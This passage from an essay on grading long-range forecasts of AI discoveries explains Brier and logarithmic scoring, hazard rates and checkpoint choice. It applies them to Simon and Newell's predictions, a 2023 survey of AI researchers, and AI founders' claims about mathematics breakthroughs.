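| 100% | 1.00 | Infinite |

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat near-certainty. A forecaster who is certain and wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score, which later successes cannot offset. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues avoided this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* by treating forecasts of 0% as 1% and forecasts of 100% as 99%.

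The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)q<sup>2</sup>, which simplifies to (q − p)<sup>2</sup> + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The expected logarithmic score is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is also lowest when q equals p.

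A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects a Brier score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging at 50% raises the expected score to 0.25. The expected logarithmic score is 0.61 for the honest forecast, 0.76 for the exaggeration and 0.69 for the hedge.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and a better score, 0.30, for saying 100%.

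### Grading a 2050 forecast in 2030

These formulas need an outcome, and nobody will know until 2050 whether a forecast for that year was right. But evaluators can compare two forecasts much sooner by working out what each implies about the years in between.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the rate is h every year, the chance that the event happens within n years is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes a 63% chance over a century. People tend to underestimate how fast such chances accumulate.

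Suppose two hypothetical forecasts of a Nobel-level discovery by a machine are both made at the end of 2026. The slow forecast gives a 50% chance by the end of 2050, and the fast one gives 90% by the end of 2030. With a constant hazard rate, the slow forecast implies a chance of about 2.8% a year and the fast one about 44%.

The chance of a year with no qualifying discovery is therefore 97% under the slow forecast and 56% under the fast one. One such year favours the slow forecast by about 1.7 to 1, and four favour it by about 8.9 to 1. After four such years, a reader who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely should give the fast one about 10%, and a reader who initially gave the fast one 80% should give it 31%.

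This comparison shows only which of the two forecasts has done better. As long as the predicted event hasn't happened, a forecast of "never" does better than both. Four years without the event favour "never" over the slow forecast by about 1.1 to 1.

Another method is to score both forecasts at dates fixed in advance. The table uses three checkpoints and a hypothetical discovery date of 2033.

| End of | Discovery made? | Slow forecast | Its Brier score | Fast forecast | Its Brier score |
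|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | No | 11% | 0.012 | 90% | 0.810 |
| 2035 | Yes | 23% | 0.595 | 99% | 0.000 |
| 2050 | Yes | 50% | 0.250 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Total | | | 0.857 | | 0.810 |

The slow forecast scores clearly better in 2030 but slightly worse overall, with 0.86 against the fast forecast's 0.81 (lower is better). That seems fair, since the fast forecast was off by three years and the slow one had expected a much longer wait. The overall result is close enough to depend on the scoring rule, and on the logarithmic score the slow forecast does slightly better, with 2.28 against 2.31.

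The result depends even more on the checkpoints. With a checkpoint at the end of every year to 2050, the fast forecast would win easily, with a score of 3.97 against 7.75, because the slow one would be penalized for the same mistake every year from 2033 onwards. Whoever runs the comparison has to choose the checkpoint dates before anyone knows the outcome.

Comparing the probability of the discovery's actual year under each forecast avoids the need to choose checkpoints. For a discovery in 2033, the probability is 2.4% under the slow forecast and 1.4% under the fast one. Six years without the discovery would have favoured the slow forecast by about 27 to 1, and the discovery in the seventh would have favoured the fast one by about 15 to 1, leaving the slow one ahead by 1.7 to 1. This method is better when forecasters give a probability for every year. Most give only one or two dates, in which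 case checkpoints on those dates require less guesswork.

Organisers can also reward careful thinking about the distant future before any outcome is known. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters score higher the more closely they predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament that used this method for long-run questions. But a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong scores poorly.

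### When the chance changes from year to year

A constant hazard rate is convenient but probably wrong for machine discovery. AI systems are improving, so the chance of a discovery in 2030 should be higher than in 2027. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave several dates for AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem. Their median answers imply a rate of about 4% a year until 2030 and almost 7% a year in the 2030s.

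The assumption matters most before a forecast falls due. Suppose the fast forecaster gives a 10% chance for 2027, 20% for 2028, 50% for 2029 and 72% for 2030, each assuming it hasn't happened earlier. The total chance by the end of 2030 is still 90%. But if nothing happens in 2027, the odds favour the slow forecast by only 1.08 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1. If nothing happens in all four years, they favour it by 8.9 to 1 either way. It would therefore be unfair to declare the fast forecaster beaten at the end of 2027 without asking how the probability was spread over the four years.

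A reader who doesn't know which forecast to trust should lower their estimate of the yearly chance of a discovery as years pass without one. If they start by giving each forecast a 50% chance of being right, their estimate for 2027 is 23%. After four years without a discovery, they have mostly stopped believing the fast forecast, and their estimate for 2031 is about 7%.

A year can also seem to have produced no discovery because confirmation takes time. A discovery made in 2029 may not be confirmed until 2032, as the long dispute over the A-Lab's materials suggests. Suppose outsiders confirm only half of such discoveries by the end of 2030. The chance of seeing no confirmed discovery by then is 55% on the fast forecast and about 95% on the slow one, so seeing none favours the slow forecast by only 1.7 to 1. Four years without a confirmed discovery would then be no stronger evidence than one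 year in which everybody knew that no discovery had been made.

### Forecasts without a number

Most of the public predictions come without a probability. When Sam Rodriques said that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest", he sounded confident, but people use such phrases for anything from a strong hunch to near-certainty. The best solution is to ask the forecaster for a probability. If that fails, a scorer can try several probabilities that the phrase might mean and see whether the conclusion changes.

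| Possible meaning of "by 2030" | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | How far a miss favours the slow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 8.9 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 17.8 to 1 |

The score varies a great deal between readings, but the ranking does not. On every reading, somebody who gave 11% scores better if the goal is missed, and the person who said "by 2030" scores better if it is met. We can therefore often tell who did better without knowing exactly how well either did.

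The same method works for sceptics who name no date. A scorer can treat "it won't happen" as a 1% or 5% probability at each checkpoint. Such a forecast will score very well in the early years, but it can lose that advantage at a single checkpoint if the event happens.

Forecasts of quantities also need a stated margin of error before anyone can mark them right or wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews old predictions, including one from 1980, given without a margin, that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was good for most purposes, but it can't be scored as right or wrong.

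### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, made some of the field's most famous predictions. In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon (1998) trace them to a 1957 meeting of operations researchers and a paper published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell as predicting that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The other two predictions concerned music and psychology.

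The chess prediction clearly failed. No computer was close to champion standard by 1968, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov only in 1997, 40 years after the meeting. *ComputerChess History*, written while Kasparov was still unbeaten, says the prediction failed because researchers grossly underestimated the complexity of human thought.

People could disagree about whether the prediction about a theorem came true. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Mathematicians were impressed, but few would have called the result important to the rest of mathematics. A much stronger candidate came in May 2026, when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician writes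 that a human-written paper with this result would have deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. By that judgment, the prediction came true after 69 years. Someone could still object that the machine didn't "discover" the theorem, because people had posed the problem.

Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, so their scores depend on how likely "will" meant. Each of the two predictions scores 0.81 if it meant 90% and 0.36 if it meant 60%, which is still worse than always saying 50%. Even 60% fits the later record badly, because a 60% chance within ten years, at a constant hazard rate, leaves only a 2.6% chance of waiting more than 40 years for a computer chess champion.

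Those who said a machine would never be chess champion were eventually proved wrong too. Suppose three people made forecasts about this in 1957, and we score the forecasts in 1967 and again in 2000.

| Forecaster | By 1967 | By 2000 | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Cautious | 5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| "Never" | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

In 1967 the third forecaster had a perfect score, so anyone who stopped grading then would have concluded that outright dismissal was the best way to forecast AI.

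In *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Howlett (2026) reports that a mathematician compared the new result with Deep Blue's victory. The predictions for chess and mathematics both came true decades late, so a missed deadline is much better evidence that a forecaster misjudged the timing than that the achievement is impossible.

### The survey of AI researchers in 2023

AI researchers made the opposite mistake about mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast put the 50% date for AI solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium problems, at 2050, the same year as Kitano's target.

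The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues includes the full wording, in which an AI would receive a list of such problems and "solve one without more input from humans". The forecast was for when this would become feasible, meaning one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, less than three years after the survey. Mathematicians coordinated the agents, so it is arguable whether the solution met the condition about human input. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline but "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. OpenAI's October results fit the condition's wording better because most came from single prompts. The Riemann proof fits it less well because Levent Alpöge guided the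 work.

If October 2026 counts, the event came after three years, whereas the researchers had given it an even chance of happening within 27. Assuming a constant hazard rate, their forecast implies a probability of about 7% for the first three years, which scores 0.86 on the Brier rule and 2.60 on the logarithmic rule. The real probability may be somewhat higher, because the survey averaged the views of people who disagreed, and some of them may have expected early success. The forecast still missed badly, and its use of the word "feasible" makes the miss slightly worse, because a laboratory that solved the problem in September 2026 within a year of starting must have been able to do so before then.

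The researchers also seem to have had the order wrong. They expected AI to produce theorems fit for top journals after 22 years and to solve a famous problem five years later, but AI has solved famous problems first. The question about theorems required AI to produce them routinely and to choose them itself, and people still choose most of the problems.

The wording of the questions also affected the survey's forecasts. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116, although the two descriptions are very similar. Within the question about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability reached 50% in 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it in 34. It helps to check which version of the question people answered before scoring such a forecast.

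### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A single miss, even a large one, is little evidence about how well people forecast in general. Even an honest, well-informed forecaster will be wrong about one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence. Collections of old forecasts are more useful, but good ones are rare. Many old predictions are too vague to judge, and others depend on measurements nobody continued, as Open Philanthropy notes.

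Tetlock and colleagues studied 25-year forecasts by returning to questions that specialists and other well-informed people had answered in 1988 and 1997. The questions were about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Such things change slowly, so the forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right.

| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score |
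|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons and no better on borders. Accuracy fell on both subjects for dates further ahead, about two and a half times as fast on borders. The scores look low mainly because the events were rare. Only 12% of the nuclear possibilities came about within 25 years, so saying "no" every time would have scored 0.12. The specialists' advantage came mostly from telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the topics it covered were far more stable than AI research. It shows that some 25-year forecasts can be good, but it would be rash to expect the same accuracy in forecasts of a machine's first great discovery.

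Evidence about AI itself covers shorter periods. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech. By Levermore's reading, the researchers expected about nine to become feasible within five and a half years, and ten did. Their Brier score was 0.19. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.27).

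This suggests that the researchers judged the general pace well. They were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 31% chance, based on the 10 of 32 that succeeded, would have scored 0.21. In another version of the post, Levermore puts the researchers' score at 0.21, which would mean they did no better than that simple forecast. But the simple forecast relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in 2016 that ten tasks would succeed.

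More recent forecasts of AI have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament that used reciprocal scoring, with 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' probabilities with the results that language models later achieved.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
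| MMLU, questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Multiplying the three probabilities in each column gives the specialists an advantage of about 17 to 1. This ratio overstates their advantage, because the same advance in language models improved all three results. Across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, including those outside AI, specialists and superforecasters did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

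Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. As AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises it, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. None of these studies covers laboratory discoveries, where the record is still too limited to test any forecaster.

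### Do founders forecast differently from outsiders?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that the great majority of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply much slower progress than AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagree with each other. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

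On mathematics, the founders' forecasts have been closer so far. Demis Hassabis's forecast for a Millennium problem was off by only about two months, though OpenAI solved it. The panel's median forecast implies about a 6% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, counting the date of the solution rather than the prize. Hassabis gave no probability, but if his forecast is treated as one about AI in general, any figure above 6% would have scored better than the panel's at the end of the year. The panel would have scored better at the end of July, just after his deadline.

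The sceptical forecasts on Metaculus were partly about things other than AI's capability. At one point, the 18 forecasters on its question about an AI working independently gave a 27% chance of this happening before 2030, with a median date of August 2035. They may have expected AI to be capable earlier but the required journal publication to take years.

Founders are likely to be both better informed and more biased. They see unreleased models and know what their companies will try next, but they also raise money on their predictions long before anyone can score them. Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to exaggerate the risks that made their own subject seem important, but on nuclear weapons the specialists overestimated less than the others did. This is mildly reassuring about expertise, though these specialists answered anonymously and had nothing to sell.

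Another problem is that people remember the founders who were right. Suppose 20 founders each promise a different breakthrough, and each breakthrough independently has a 10% chance of arriving on time. There is an 88% chance that at least one founder succeeds, and anyone who does will look far-sighted. A fair comparison would include all 20 promises, recorded when the founders made them.

The founders' success in mathematics should raise confidence in their forecasts for other work that a computer can check, but much less in their forecasts for materials and medicine. Founders have no comparable record in those fields, and the companies that promised to make drug trials more successful have so far disappointed. An outsider could reasonably take OpenAI's dates for automated AI research more seriously than a promise of a new superconductor by the same year.

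### Promises meant to inspire

Some people will object that a promise like Kitano's is meant to inspire, and that grading it misses the point. Such a goal can be worth pursuing even if nobody reaches it. If a government punished every missed target, researchers would soon promise only what they had already done.

This is a good reason not to grade a goal as if it were a forecast of 100%. But other people use these dates to decide where to invest, what to study and which laboratories to close, and for them the probability matters. People who make bold predictions also tend to want credit when the predictions come true. In 1998, a year after Deep Blue's victory, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and told Rapaport that he would make them again in the same position. He was entitled to be proud of seeing so early what computers might do, but anyone who scores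 the predictions as futurology has to include the ten-year deadline.

Crediting forecasts that come true and excusing failed ones as inspiration also encourages exaggeration. If forecasters get more praise for a correct forecast the more confident they were, and no penalty for a wrong one, their best strategy is to assign 100% probability to everything they predict.

Founders can avoid the problem by stating the goal and its probability separately. The head of a materials company might say, "We are trying to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2035, and we think we have a 10% chance." Investors could still find that attractive if success would be valuable enough. If the company failed, the forecast would score 0.01.

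Believers and sceptics could also choose the tests together. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate questions on which they expect different answers, and stake their reputations on the results. Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu have already done something similar by betting on mathematics papers. A bet between Rodriques and Subbarao Kambhampati on a discovery in medicine by 2030 would be at least as informative, because both would have to state their confidence.
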